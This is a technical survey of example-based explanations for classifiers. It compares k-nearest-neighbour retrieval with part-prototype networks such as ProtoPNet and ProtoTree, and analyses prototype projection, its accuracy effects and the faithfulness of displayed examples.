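# Retrieved training cases and learned part-prototypes as explanations of image classifiers

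## Explaining a classification by pointing to training examples

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as the species of a bird. Most are neural networks, which learn millions of numerical weights from a training set of labelled photographs, and nobody can tell from those weights why the network gave a particular label. One family of methods explains a label by showing it alongside training images, or pieces of them, that resemble the new photograph.

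Two kinds of image classifier explain decisions by pointing to training examples. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) keeps whole training photographs, retrieves the ones most similar to the input and predicts their most common label. A part-prototype network learns a set of vectors, each standing for a part of an object such as a head or a wing, and scores a new photograph by how closely some region of it matches each vector. The explanation unit is the single thing a person sees as evidence for a decision. In kNN it is a retrieved case, which is a whole, unmodified training photograph, while in a part-prototype network it is a part-prototype, displayed as a patch of a training photograph.

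Researchers test most of these methods on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, most with 60 photographs each. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected the pictures from Flickr and had online workers mark 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes on them. The task is hard for people too, because many sparrow species look nearly the same even to expert birdwatchers, and a single species can look quite different in flight, on water or half hidden by branches. The usual split gives 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that the images overlap with ImageNet, the large general collection on which most networks are first trained, so some test photographs may already have been used in training.

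### Neighbours that vote

Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works badly, since a small shift of the bird changes almost every pixel. A modern kNN first uses a neural network to turn each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) uses ResNet-50, a standard image network whose last convolutional layer divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid and computes 2,048 numbers for each cell. Averaging over the 49 cells gives one list of 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph.

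The distance between two photographs is then the cosine distance between their embeddings u and v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance between the two lists is 0 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and it grows with the angle between them. The classifier computes this distance from the new photograph to every training photograph and keeps the k nearest. Nguyen and colleagues tried k at 10, 20, 50 and 100 and chose 20. The classifier predicts the most common species among the 20 and uses that species' share of them as the confidence score, so 14 out of 20 gives 70%.

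The displayed explanation shows a person only some of the cases used in the computation. It includes at most five neighbours, all from the predicted species, and omits any that voted for another species.

The stored cases need no training, but the embedding used to compare them does, and accuracy depends heavily on it. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kNN on CUB twice with the same stored bird images, changing only the features used to measure similarity. Accuracy was 54.72% with features learned from ImageNet and 85.46% with features learned from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

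### Part-prototypes that score

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first part-prototype network, ProtoPNet. It also starts with a convolutional network, which produces a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors called latent patches, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. ProtoPNet keeps all 49 latent patches instead of averaging them into one embedding, and compares each of them with each prototype, a learned vector of the same length. In the experiments on birds, each species has ten prototypes of its own.

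For one prototype and one latent patch, the network computes the squared distance d² between the two vectors and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. A distant patch gets a score close to 0, because the fraction approaches 1. A perfect match gets log(1/ε), which is about 9.2 if ε is 0.0001. The score rises steeply only when the distance is small, so one close match can outweigh several weak ones.

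Each prototype now has 49 scores, one per cell, and the network keeps the highest, which measures how strongly the part is present anywhere in the picture. Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. The head prototype of that species scores 3.954 at its best location, while that of the Brewer's sparrow, a similar bird, scores 1.447. Solving the formula for squared distance, ignoring ε, gives about 0.02 for the correct species and 0.31 for the Brewer's sparrow, roughly sixteen times as large.

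The last layer multiplies each prototype's maximum by a weight and adds up the products for each species. A softmax function turns the sums into probabilities. During the first stage of training, the weight is 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. A later stage drives the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid arguments of the form "it must be this species, since it is not that one". Each species' total is then close to a weighted sum of points for its own prototypes. In their worked example, a red-bellied woodpecker gets 6.499 points for its head and 4.392 for its wing. These points are weighted and added to those from the species' other prototypes.

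The prototypes are learned during training. One term of the training objective pulls some latent patch of every training photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes the patches away from the prototypes of other species. The projection step then replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its class, so that every prototype can be illustrated with a real photograph.

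To show the prototype, the network then enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of pixels in the enlarged map. Because drawing the rectangle and computing the score follow separate rules, the displayed region can differ from the pixels that produced the score, a fault known as spatial misalignment. Retrieving a whole photograph avoids this problem but doesn't show the viewer where in the picture the resemblance lies.

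### One photograph through both methods

An invented task makes the contrast concrete. There are two species, the redcap and the barwing, and a network whose grid has only 2 by 2 cells with two numbers in each. Suppose that the first number rises with redness and the second with striping (real features rarely have such tidy meanings). A new photograph gives these four latent patches:

- top left, over the head: (0.9, 0.1)
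- top right, background: (0.1, 0.2)
- bottom left, over the wing: (0.1, 0.8)
- bottom right, background: (0.1, 0.1)

For kNN, the average of the four cells is the embedding, (0.3, 0.3). Five training photographs are in store.

| Training photograph | Species | Embedding | Cosine distance to the new photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | redcap | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.010 |
| 2 | redcap | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.106 |
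| 3 | redcap | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.051 |
| 4 | barwing | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.019 |
| 5 | barwing | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.143 |

With k = 3, the votes come from photographs 1, 4 and 3. The classifier predicts redcap by two votes to one, with a confidence of 67%. Under the display rule of Nguyen and colleagues, a person sees photographs 1 and 3 in full. Photograph 4 is not shown, although it is the second most similar of all, because its vote was for the barwing.

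The part-prototype network has two prototypes for each species. Suppose ε is 0.0001 and each prototype has weight 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

| Part-prototype | Vector | Best-matching cell | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| redcap head, from photograph 2 | (0.8, 0.1) | top left | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| redcap wing, from photograph 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | bottom left | 0.05 | 3.04 |
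| barwing head, from photograph 4 | (0.6, 0.1) | top left | 0.09 | 2.49 |
| barwing wing, from photograph 5 | (0.2, 0.9) | bottom left | 0.02 | 3.93 |

The redcap scores 7.65 and the barwing 6.42, which the softmax turns into 77% and 23%. A person sees the new bird's head next to a head cut from photograph 2, with the score 4.61, and the new bird's wing next to a wing cut from photograph 1, with the score 3.04.

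Both methods classify the new picture as a redcap, but on different evidence. Photograph 2 is not among the nearest neighbours in the kNN because, as a whole, it is not similar enough to the new picture, yet its head is the strongest single piece of evidence in the part-prototype method. The new bird's wing matches the barwing's wing better than the redcap's, which counts against the prediction. A viewer can see this only if the display includes the barwing's score sheet.

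Neither display shows which property made two things similar. In the toy network, the first number stands for redness by definition. In a real network, a matched head could get its score from its colour, shape or texture, and the viewer has to guess which. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) list this among the field's open problems in *This looks like what?*, a survey of part-prototype models, and it applies equally to retrieved photographs.

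### Where the two designs came from

Nearest-neighbour classification is decades older than deep learning. Its use with deep networks to explain predictions owes much to *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018). The method uses cosine similarity to find an input's nearest training examples at every layer of a trained network, 75 per layer in the experiments. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. It then compares this count with the counts for a held-out set of labelled examples, and predicts the label for which the largest share of those examples had counts at least as high. The neighbours' labels thus replace the network's own output. Accuracy was 99.1% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, against 99.2% for the plain network, and it rose slightly on house numbers and traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel were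 mainly concerned with security. They wanted a warning when the training data did not support a prediction, for instance on an image that an attacker had altered, and the explanations were partly a by-product.

The first learned prototypes represented whole images. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network reconstructs the image from that code. For MNIST, the code has 40 numbers in place of 784 pixels. The method learns 15 prototype vectors in the same space as these codes. To classify a digit, it computes the squared distance from the digit's code to each prototype, then takes a weighted sum of the distances for each class. The important weights are strongly negative, so a large distance from the typical 7 counts heavily against the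 label 7. The decoder turns each prototype vector into an image for display.

In an example from Li and colleagues, the three prototypes closest to a handwritten 6 decode to three styles of 6, and the network gives the label 6 a probability of 99.99%. The network's test accuracy was 99.22%, against 99.23% for a comparable ordinary network. The architecture alone does not force prototypes to look like real digits, so Li and colleagues added one training term that keeps every prototype near some encoded training image and another that keeps every training image near some prototype. When they removed the first term on a second dataset, of rendered cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like cars.

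According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder fails to produce realistic prototype images on ordinary photographs. ProtoPNet has no decoder. Each of its prototypes represents a single cell of the grid instead of a whole image, and is illustrated with a picture from the training set. Comparing parts also lets different regions of one photograph match different training images.

In a survey, Elhadri and colleagues found 1,395 works citing ProtoPNet and kept 53 from leading venues that proposed, applied or evaluated part-prototype models, or surveyed the field. Forty-two of these deal with images. Publication rose until 2023, then fell. They judge that part-prototype models have not become a competitive alternative to explaining an ordinary network after the fact.

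### Stored or learned, whole or part, many or few

Psychologists have long debated a similar choice. Exemplar theories hold that people remember individual members of a category and compare new things with all of them, while prototype theories hold that people abstract a central member and compare new things with that. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018) argue in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* that the two differ mathematically only in how many points represent a category.

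Example-based explanations of image classifiers differ in three ways. An explanation unit can be stored, meaning copied from the training set, or learned, meaning adjusted during training to help the classifier. It can cover a whole image or a part. The model can also keep many or few points for comparison. These differences are separate, because although kNN and ProtoPNet are at opposite ends of all three, other methods mix them.

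Condensed nearest neighbour, an algorithm that Hart published in 1968 and that Zubek and Kuncheva describe step by step, stores only a few whole, real cases. It starts with one training example in the store and goes through the rest in random order, adding each example that the current store misclassifies. It stops when a full pass adds nothing. The stored examples tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, so they include many unusual ones, and presenting them to a person as typical could mislead.

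Li and colleagues' network also uses a few whole images, but it learns them. Nguyen and colleagues built two classifiers that compare parts without learned prototypes, storing every training photograph instead. Both find the 50 nearest photographs by whole-image distance, re-rank them by the five best-matching pairs of patches, and classify the image by a vote among the top 20. The viewer sees real photographs with the matched patches marked.

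ProtoPNet's prototypes are partly stored and partly learned. Training adjusts each prototype vector freely, and projection then replaces it with a copy of a latent patch from a real photograph. Training determines which patch is copied.

If people do better with a kNN display than with a ProtoPNet display, the cause could be that kNN shows real cases, that it shows whole images, or that it puts fewer items on the screen. To identify the cause, an experiment must vary one of these differences while holding the other two fixed.

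### Neighbours that decide and neighbours looked up afterwards

Two systems can show the same photograph with the caption "similar training case" but retrieve it for different purposes. The kNN described above uses the neighbours to produce the label. In the other kind of system, an ordinary network produces the label, and a separate search then finds training cases that resemble the input, to make the label understandable.

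Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call the second arrangement a twin-system. In their example, a network that predicts house prices may be accurate but doesn't explain its predictions. A second module explains them by retrieving similar houses, with their known prices, from the same dataset. To find similar houses, it weights each feature (size, location, number of rooms) by an estimate, taken from the network, of how much that feature matters. From 1,102 search results, Keane and Kenny identified 34 papers that describe true twin-systems, the earliest from 1999. They excluded pipelines in which a network only supplies features and the neighbours make the prediction, which is how the kNN of Nguyen and colleagues works.

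Training cases retrieved after a prediction can help explain it. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a network that misread a handwritten 6 as a 1. The nearest training case is a 1 that looks much like the 6, which seems to explain the error. The paper's method weights each neuron's activity by its connection to the predicted class, so the search favours cases with the same predicted class and the same influential features. Older methods compared only raw activity.

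Deleting the displayed photographs affects the two arrangements differently. Removing photographs 1 and 3, the two on display, from the toy kNN above changes its prediction, because the three nearest are now 4, 2 and 5, and the barwing wins by two votes to one. Removing the same photographs from the search module of a twin-system changes only the explanation, because the trained network still returns the same label. How well after-the-fact neighbours reflect the decision depends on how well the search imitates the network, which has to be measured.

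Li and colleagues object to after-the-fact explanations in general because one can often construct several convincing but conflicting accounts of a single classification, none of them correct. Chen and colleagues extend the objection to prototypes. One can take any ordinary network, find the image patches that most strongly activate one of its units and call them prototypes, but those patches played no part in the computation. The objection is sound, but it shows only that after-the-fact examples are not guaranteed to reflect how the network classified the image. It does not establish how strong that guarantee is for built-in examples.

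### Faithfulness and usability

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Usability is how much the explanation helps a person do a task, such as rejecting a wrong prediction. Assessing them requires different evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language models, but their argument also applies to image classifiers. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

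An unfaithful explanation can even be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer, yet users would do better with them, since a silly-looking explanation signals an error. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out user performance, and human judgment generally, as evidence of faithfulness.

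An explanation can easily be faithful but useless. A list of the cosine distances from a new bird photograph to all 5,994 training photographs in CUB, with the 20 smallest in bold, would record almost perfectly how a kNN classifier reached its vote, but hardly anyone could use it to catch a mistake. Cutting the list to five photographs makes it readable but less faithful, because it leaves out the dissenting votes.

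If a display of training examples makes every prediction look right, people will accept the wrong ones too, and they may do worse than with no explanation. A useful display has to be less convincing when the model is wrong.

Designers of kNN and part-prototype classifiers often claim that their explanations are faithful by construction, because the displayed units take part in the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg treat any such claim as a hypothesis that needs the same tests as an after-the-fact method. They also doubt that a yes-or-no verdict is worth seeking, because every explanation simplifies and so will depart from the model on some input. They propose asking how faithful a method is on a given task and for given inputs. For a ProtoPNet, that could mean measuring how often the displayed rectangle covers the pixels that produced the score. For a kNN, it could mean measuring how often the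 vote is close but the five displayed photographs don't show it.

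## What projection onto training patches changes, in theory and in measured accuracy

Training a ProtoPNet produces prototype vectors that do not exactly match any patch of a training photograph. Projection replaces each one with the vector of an actual training patch, so the network then compares a new bird photograph with patches of photographs it was trained on. Because projection changes the learned prototype vectors, it can also change the network's predictions.

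### From a free vector to a copied patch

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages and can repeat the cycle. The first stage uses gradient descent to adjust the prototypes and the convolutional layers (the backbone) together, while the last-layer weights stay fixed. The second stage is projection. The third stage adjusts only the last-layer weights.

The cluster cost, one term of the first stage's objective, influences how far the prototypes end up from real patches. For each training photograph, it takes the smallest squared distance between any of the photograph's latent patches and any prototype of its species, then averages these distances over all photographs. A prototype can lie far from every patch without adding to the cost, as long as other prototypes of its species are close to the photographs' patches. Li and colleagues' network had a term that kept every prototype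 near some training image. ProtoPNet has no such term and relies on projection to move stray prototypes onto training patches.

For a prototype p of species k, the projection update is

p ← arg min ‖z − p‖, over all z in Z

where Z is the set of all latent patches from the training photographs of species k. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species and each has 49 cells, so the search covers roughly 1,470 candidates, not counting altered copies of the photographs.

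In the toy example above, suppose that training had left the redcap head prototype at (0.86, 0.14). Projection moves it a distance of 0.07 to the nearest redcap patch, which is at (0.8, 0.1) and comes from photograph 2. The new bird's head at (0.9, 0.1) scores 5.72 against this prototype before projection and 4.61 afterwards. If the other prototypes stay where they are, the redcap's total falls from 8.76 to 7.65 while the barwing's remains at 6.42. The model still predicts redcap, but with about half its former lead. Such a short move lowers the score by more than a point because the similarity formula is steepest where the distance is close to zero.

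The third stage can repair some of this damage by adjusting the last-layer weights to reduce classification error on the training photographs. In the toy network, raising the weight of the redcap head from 1 to 1.24 would restore the lost points for this photograph. But the same weight applies to every photograph, and projection changed the head's score by a different amount on each. Refitting can therefore change the prototypes' relative weights, but it can't restore a distinction that is no longer present in a prototype's scores.

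### When the gap closes and when it reopens

The projection gap is the distance between a learned prototype and its nearest training patch, together with the change in the model's output when the patch replaces the prototype. A retrieved case has no such gap because kNN compares the input with the embedding of the retrieved image, so there is no learned prototype to replace.

After projection, there is no gap between the prototype and the training patch at inference either, because the network compares the input with the patch's own vector. Any loss of accuracy occurs earlier, when projection moves the prototype to that vector. The displayed rectangle may still not match the pixels that produced the score.

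Training the backbone further after projection reopens the gap between a prototype and its training patch. The updated backbone computes new values for the patch, while the prototype keeps its old values or drifts from them. A kNN classifier would have the same problem if someone retrained its embedding network without recomputing the stored embeddings. Refitting the last layer doesn't reopen the gap, because it changes neither the backbone nor the prototypes.

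The original ProtoPNet projected its prototypes only at epochs 10, 20 and 30 and let them move away from the training patches in between, according to *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which describes a prototype network for recordings of brain activity. Projecting partway through training keeps prototypes from wandering into regions of the latent space that contain no training data, but only the last projection matters for the explanation. In *Deep Prototypical-Parts Ease Morphological Kidney Stone Identification*, Flores-Araiza, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2023) run ten epochs of backbone training, a projection and 20 epochs of last-layer training, and repeat the cycle three times. They take their final model from one of the last-layer phases, so its prototypes have already been projected. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, likewise project after fine-tuning and before refitting the classifier.

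### A guarantee that needs a very large lead

Chen and colleagues prove a result, their Theorem 2.1, about when projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged. It concerns a single photograph that the network classifies correctly before projection, and it makes four assumptions:

- The patch of the photograph that best matches a prototype before projection is still its best match afterwards.
- Each prototype moves by no more than a set fraction of its distance to that patch. The fraction depends on a number δ between 0 and 1. For the correct species it is √(1+δ) − 1, and the patch must also lie within √(1−δ) of the prototype. For other species it is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ), and the permitted move is shorter still by √ε.
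- Every species has the same number of prototypes, m'.
- The last-layer weight is 1 between a prototype and its own species and 0 between a prototype and any other.

Under these assumptions, the total for the correct species (its logit, the number that enters the softmax) can fall by at most

Δ = m' log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and the logit of any other species can rise by at most the same amount. If the correct species leads the runner-up by at least 2Δ, the prediction cannot change.

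The product (1+δ)(2−δ) approaches 2 at both ends of the range of δ and peaks at 2.25 in the middle, so with ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per species, Δ always lies between 6.9 and 8.1. The guarantee therefore applies only if the correct species leads the runner-up by at least 13.9 logits, even when projection hardly moves the prototypes. A lead of that size means the softmax probability of the correct species is about a million times that of the runner-up.

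A species would need a lead larger than the red-bellied woodpecker's combined head and wing scores in Chen and colleagues' worked example, which add up to 10.9. In their sparrow example, the correct head prototype beats the rival's by 2.5, so a lead of 13.9 is possible if most of the ten prototypes discriminate about as well. But a classification with that lead would be very confident, and projection is least likely to change such classifications anyway.

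One would expect a bound on the effect of a move to vanish as the move does. The assumptions show why this one doesn't. Write d₀ for the distance from a correct-species prototype to its patch before projection and d₁ for the distance afterwards. The fall in similarity is the logarithm of a product of two fractions:

(d₁² + ε) / (d₀² + ε) × (d₀² + 1) / (d₁² + 1)

The first fraction is at most 1+δ, a value it reaches only when the prototype ends up as far from the patch as the assumptions allow. The second is at most 2−δ, which it reaches only when d₁ is zero and the prototype lands exactly on the patch. The published expression is the product of these two bounds, but a prototype cannot move away from a patch and land on it at the same time. As δ shrinks to zero, the first bound goes to 1 and the second to 2, so the expression still includes log 2 per prototype that corresponds to no real loss.

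Treating the two fractions together gives a much better bound from the same assumptions. Similarity always falls as distance grows, so the worst case is when the prototype moves away, which makes the second fraction less than 1. The loss per prototype is then at most log(1+δ). A similar argument limits the rise for a wrong species to −2 log(1−θ) per prototype, where θ is the permitted fraction. For δ = 0.1 and ten prototypes, a lead of about 2 logits is enough, compared with 14.7 under the published bound. Projection over a short enough distance is therefore safer than the theorem suggests.

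The assumption about distance is harder to satisfy, because the better a prototype already matches the new photograph, the less it may move. In the toy example, the redcap head moves 0.07 when the new bird's head is only 0.057 away. No value of δ permits that, so the theorem does not apply to the photograph. Together, the two conditions for the correct species limit each of its prototypes to a move of at most about 0.17, whatever δ is. Chen and colleagues write that the cluster cost assures small moves, but it sets no limit for a prototype that is not close to any photograph.

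The theorem also assumes that the last layer gives weight 1 to a species' own prototypes and 0 to all others, but at the first projection the others have weight −0.5. With that weight, each species' logit equals 1.5 times the sum of its own similarities, minus an amount that is the same for all species. The ranking doesn't change, and every lead is 1.5 times as large. The required lead grows by the same factor, from 13.9 to 20.8, so the condition is no harder to meet. Once the last layer has been trained, a species' prototypes can have unequal weights, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover later projections.

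### Accuracy with and without projection

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) note that projection may lower accuracy, because moving the prototypes can raise the classification error that training had minimised. Two groups have published figures for the drop in accuracy.

Peng, He and Chen (2025), in *ProtoSolo*, argue for dropping projection. Their network, ProtoSolo, has ten prototypes per class but classifies by the best-matching one alone, so that a person has only one to inspect. Each prototype stands for a pattern across the whole picture, in the form of a feature map (one channel's values over all 49 cells), whereas a ProtoPNet prototype stands for all channels at one cell. To test projection, Peng and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and ProtoSolo for ten epochs without it, then trained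 only the last layer until the losses settled.

In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) built ProtoTree, a decision tree with one part-prototype at each branching point. Most of a photograph's weight goes to the right branch if the photograph contains a good match for the prototype, and to the left branch otherwise. They project the prototypes onto training patches once, after training.

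The ProtoPNet and ProtoSolo rows below come from Peng and colleagues, and the ProtoTree rows come from Nauta and colleagues. "Cars" refers to Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy without projection | Accuracy with projection | Distance from prototype to nearest training patch or map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | CUB | 79.8% | 79.2% | 1.36 |
| ProtoPNet | Cars | 89.9% | 86.1% | 1.16 |
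| ProtoSolo | CUB | 74.9% | 74.8% | 0.01 |
| ProtoSolo | Cars | 89.5% | 89.1% | 0.01 |
| ProtoTree | CUB | 82.19% | 82.20% | 0.002 |
| ProtoTree | Cars | 86.58% | 86.58% | 0.0005 |

On CUB, the difference for ProtoPNet is 0.6 points, or about 35 of the 5,794 test photographs. On Cars it is 3.8 points, which would be a serious loss of accuracy, but the two versions may not have used the same backbone. Peng and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 backbone, yet their figures for ProtoPNet with projection are identical to those that Chen and colleagues published for the smaller ResNet-34. If they copied those figures and trained only the unprojected version, the difference includes the effect of a better backbone. Another of their results also suggests a mismatch. A projected ProtoPNet with one prototype per class reaches 87.7% on Cars, above the 86.1% listed for ten, although on CUB the smaller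 version does far worse (72.6%).

Using the test set during training makes small differences in accuracy even harder to interpret. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that ProtoPNet's original code has no validation set, a separate set of labelled images for choosing between versions of a model. The code measures test accuracy and saves the model twice per epoch, before and after projection, and the test accuracy influences when training stops. Later networks inherited this code. Flores-Araiza and colleagues also chose their best kidney-stone model on test data. A half-point gap in accuracy could come from such choices as easily as from projection.

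Even at face value, 0.6 points is a small part of the accuracy ProtoPNet loses on CUB. Chen and colleagues' plain ResNet-34 scored 82.3%, about three points above the ProtoPNet built on it.

#### How close the unprojected prototypes are

Peng and colleagues use four measures to compare each unprojected prototype with its nearest training patch or feature map. For ProtoPNet on CUB, cosine similarity is 0.93, Euclidean distance is 1.36, Pearson correlation is 0.75, and Jaccard similarity, a measure of overlap, is 0.77. They conclude that prototypes match real patches closely enough without projection.

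The cosine figure overstates the match. ProtoPNet's latent patches contain no negative numbers, so even two unrelated patches have a cosine of at least 0 and often much more. Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's average first, and a value of 0.75 still allows large differences. The distance is more worrying. If 1.36 is a plain Euclidean distance in ProtoPNet's own space, a prototype that far from its nearest patch would give that patch a similarity of only 0.43, whereas a projected prototype gives its own patch about 9.2. Projection would also have to move the prototype about eight times as far as Theorem 2.1 can allow for the correct species. A prototype at that distance barely responds to any training photograph of its class, so the average probably mixes prototypes close to the data with unused ones far away, which the cluster cost permits.

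ProtoSolo's prototypes are much closer to real feature maps than ProtoPNet's, with a distance of 0.01 and 0.99 on the other three measures. Projection lowers ProtoSolo's accuracy by only 0.1 points on CUB and 0.4 on Cars. The reported gain from skipping projection is larger in ProtoPNet, where training examples match the prototypes less closely.

#### Why ProtoTree loses almost nothing

Nauta and colleagues tested five tree depths on each dataset, with five training runs per depth. Replacing the prototypes never changed mean accuracy by more than 0.03 points. These measurements isolate the effect of replacement better than any others available, because they compare the same trained trees before and after that single step.

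The way ProtoTree uses similarity explains the result. The share of a photograph's weight that goes right is e^(−distance), where distance is measured between the prototype and the closest patch. Sending nearly all of the weight right therefore requires a distance close to zero, so the prototype must be almost identical to a real patch. At ProtoTree's average distance on CUB, 0.002, the share is 99.8%, whereas at ProtoPNet's 1.36 it would be about 26%. ProtoPNet's last layer only compares sums of scores, so a prototype can be useful there even if it is some distance from every patch.

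ProtoTree's prototypes don't belong to a species, so Nauta and colleagues could also test whether it matters which training photographs are searched for the nearest patch. They searched all the photographs, then only those of species that the tree could still reach from the prototype's branching point. The restriction increased the average distance that prototypes moved by about 0.00006, and accuracy was 82.199% with it and 82.195% without it.

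Accuracy can stay the same after projection even if individual predictions change, because new errors can offset new correct predictions. A stricter test would count how many photographs get the same label before and after projection. Nauta and colleagues report only accuracy for projection, but they did measure label agreement for a different simplification, which follows only the most probable path through the tree, and found 99.9% agreement on CUB.

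Other designers have continued to use projection since ProtoSolo. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) proposes a new geometry for each class's prototypes, but it still projects every prototype onto the nearest training patch of its class and treats this step as essential to transparency.

### Showing the nearest example without projecting

An unprojected network can still display the training example nearest to each learned vector, while using the vector itself in the computation. ProtoSolo does this with feature maps. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) does it with text, in a classifier that detects propaganda in sentences from news articles.

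ProtoTEx uses BART, a pretrained language model, to turn each sentence into a vector, and computes the distance from that vector to 20 learned prototypes. A linear layer converts the distances into a prediction. One prototype represents all sentences without propaganda, because these sentences have little else in common. Training alternates between moving the prototypes towards the sentence vectors and moving the sentence vectors towards the prototypes. To explain a prediction, ProtoTEx shows the training sentence nearest to each of the five prototypes that influenced the prediction most.

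Das and colleagues call these explanations faithful by design, since the prototypes feed directly into the prediction. That is true of the prototypes, but the reader sees only a sentence near each one. The display therefore shows that a vector near the sentence contributed to the decision, but not that the model compared the input with the sentence itself or that the sentence would have produced the same score. A system could support the stronger claim by printing the distance between the prototype and the sentence, or by substituting the sentence's vector for the prototype and checking that the prediction stays the same.

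Training affects how misleading the display can be. Das and colleagues collected the five nearest training sentences to each of the 20 prototypes, 100 in all. Only 17 of these were distinct when the model was trained without normalised distances, compared with 88 with normalisation. Without it, prototypes with separate weights in the computation would often have looked identical on screen.

Projection can also be used on text. *ProtoryNet* (2020), a classifier that follows the sentiment of a document sentence by sentence, includes a projection step. Of its 200 prototypes, 92 were never matched to any sentence, and the method deletes such prototypes after training. A designer could also avoid the gap by storing every training case instead of learning prototypes. Das and colleagues tried a kNN classifier on the same BART vectors, and it did worse. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and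 false alarms into one number out of 1, averaged 0.67 over the two classes, compared with 0.75 for both ProtoTEx and BART with an ordinary output layer.

Das and colleagues also tested the display on people recruited online. The researchers chose 20 sentences, half of which the model had misclassified, and told participants that the model was wrong half the time. They collected 540 responses across their studies. In one task, participants saw five training sentences and judged what the model had decided. They were correct 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with randomly chosen ones. Random guessing would give 40%, because two of the five possible answers count as correct.

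Much of that difference comes from people who gave no verdict. With random examples, 23.3% said they had no idea, compared with 8% with ProtoTEx's examples. Among those who answered, about 54% were right with ProtoTEx's examples and 56% with random ones, so ProtoTEx's examples made people more willing to answer but no more accurate.

In the other task, participants had to recognise propaganda themselves. They were right 59% of the time with no examples and 44% with random examples. Das and colleagues then simulated models of different accuracy by selecting responses to sentences that the model had classified correctly or incorrectly. When the model was always right, showing its prediction together with the examples raised human accuracy to 84%. When it was always wrong, the same display lowered human accuracy to 26%. With a model that was right half the time, people did worse with the examples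 than with no help.

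## How many examples a model stores and how many one decision needs

ProtoTEx, a text classifier, stores 20 prototypes and shows a reader five sentences. Image classifiers usually store far more but show about as few. The number of examples a model stores does not determine how many an explanation needs, and a model that stores fewer can need more of them to explain one decision.

### Stored, compared and shown

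On CUB, four of the classifiers in this literature compare as follows. The kNN is the one that Nguyen and colleagues built.

| Classifier | Stored set | What enters one decision | Displayed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, k = 20 | 5,994 whole photographs | 5,994 distances, then 20 votes | at most 5 photographs |
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 part-prototypes | up to 2,000 similarities | about 10 part-prototypes |
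| ProtoTree | 511 part-prototypes, 202 after pruning | every branching point, with unequal weight | a path of up to 9 part-prototypes, then a label |
| ProtoPool | 202 part-prototypes | 202 similarities | at most 10 part-prototypes |

All 2,000 similarities can affect ProtoPNet's decision. Even when a species' total depends almost entirely on its own prototypes, the label also depends on how well the image matches other species' prototypes.

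A full ProtoTree with nine levels of branching points has 511 prototypes (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256), one at each branching point, and a path from the top to a leaf passes nine of them. The prediction is a weighted average over all the leaves, so every prototype contributes to it. The single path shown as an explanation is therefore only a summary, but following the most likely path alone almost never changes the predicted label on CUB.

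A short path through a tree can still be uninformative. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) object that a tree may classify a bird as a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings. Sparrows lack all three, but so do many other species.

ProtoPool lets species share prototypes. Each species has ten slots, and each slot starts with a probability of about 0.005 for each of the 202 prototypes in the pool. During training, Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to these probabilities and sharpens them until one prototype in each slot has a probability close to 1. A penalty makes two slots of one species less likely to end up with the same prototype. With 2,000 slots and 202 prototypes, each prototype is shared by about ten species on average. The prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, for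 instance, share prototypes for yellow feathers but have separate ones for head and wing.

To project a prototype that several species share, ProtoPool searches the training photographs of all those species, so the patch that illustrates a prothonotary warbler may come from a photograph of a Wilson's warbler.

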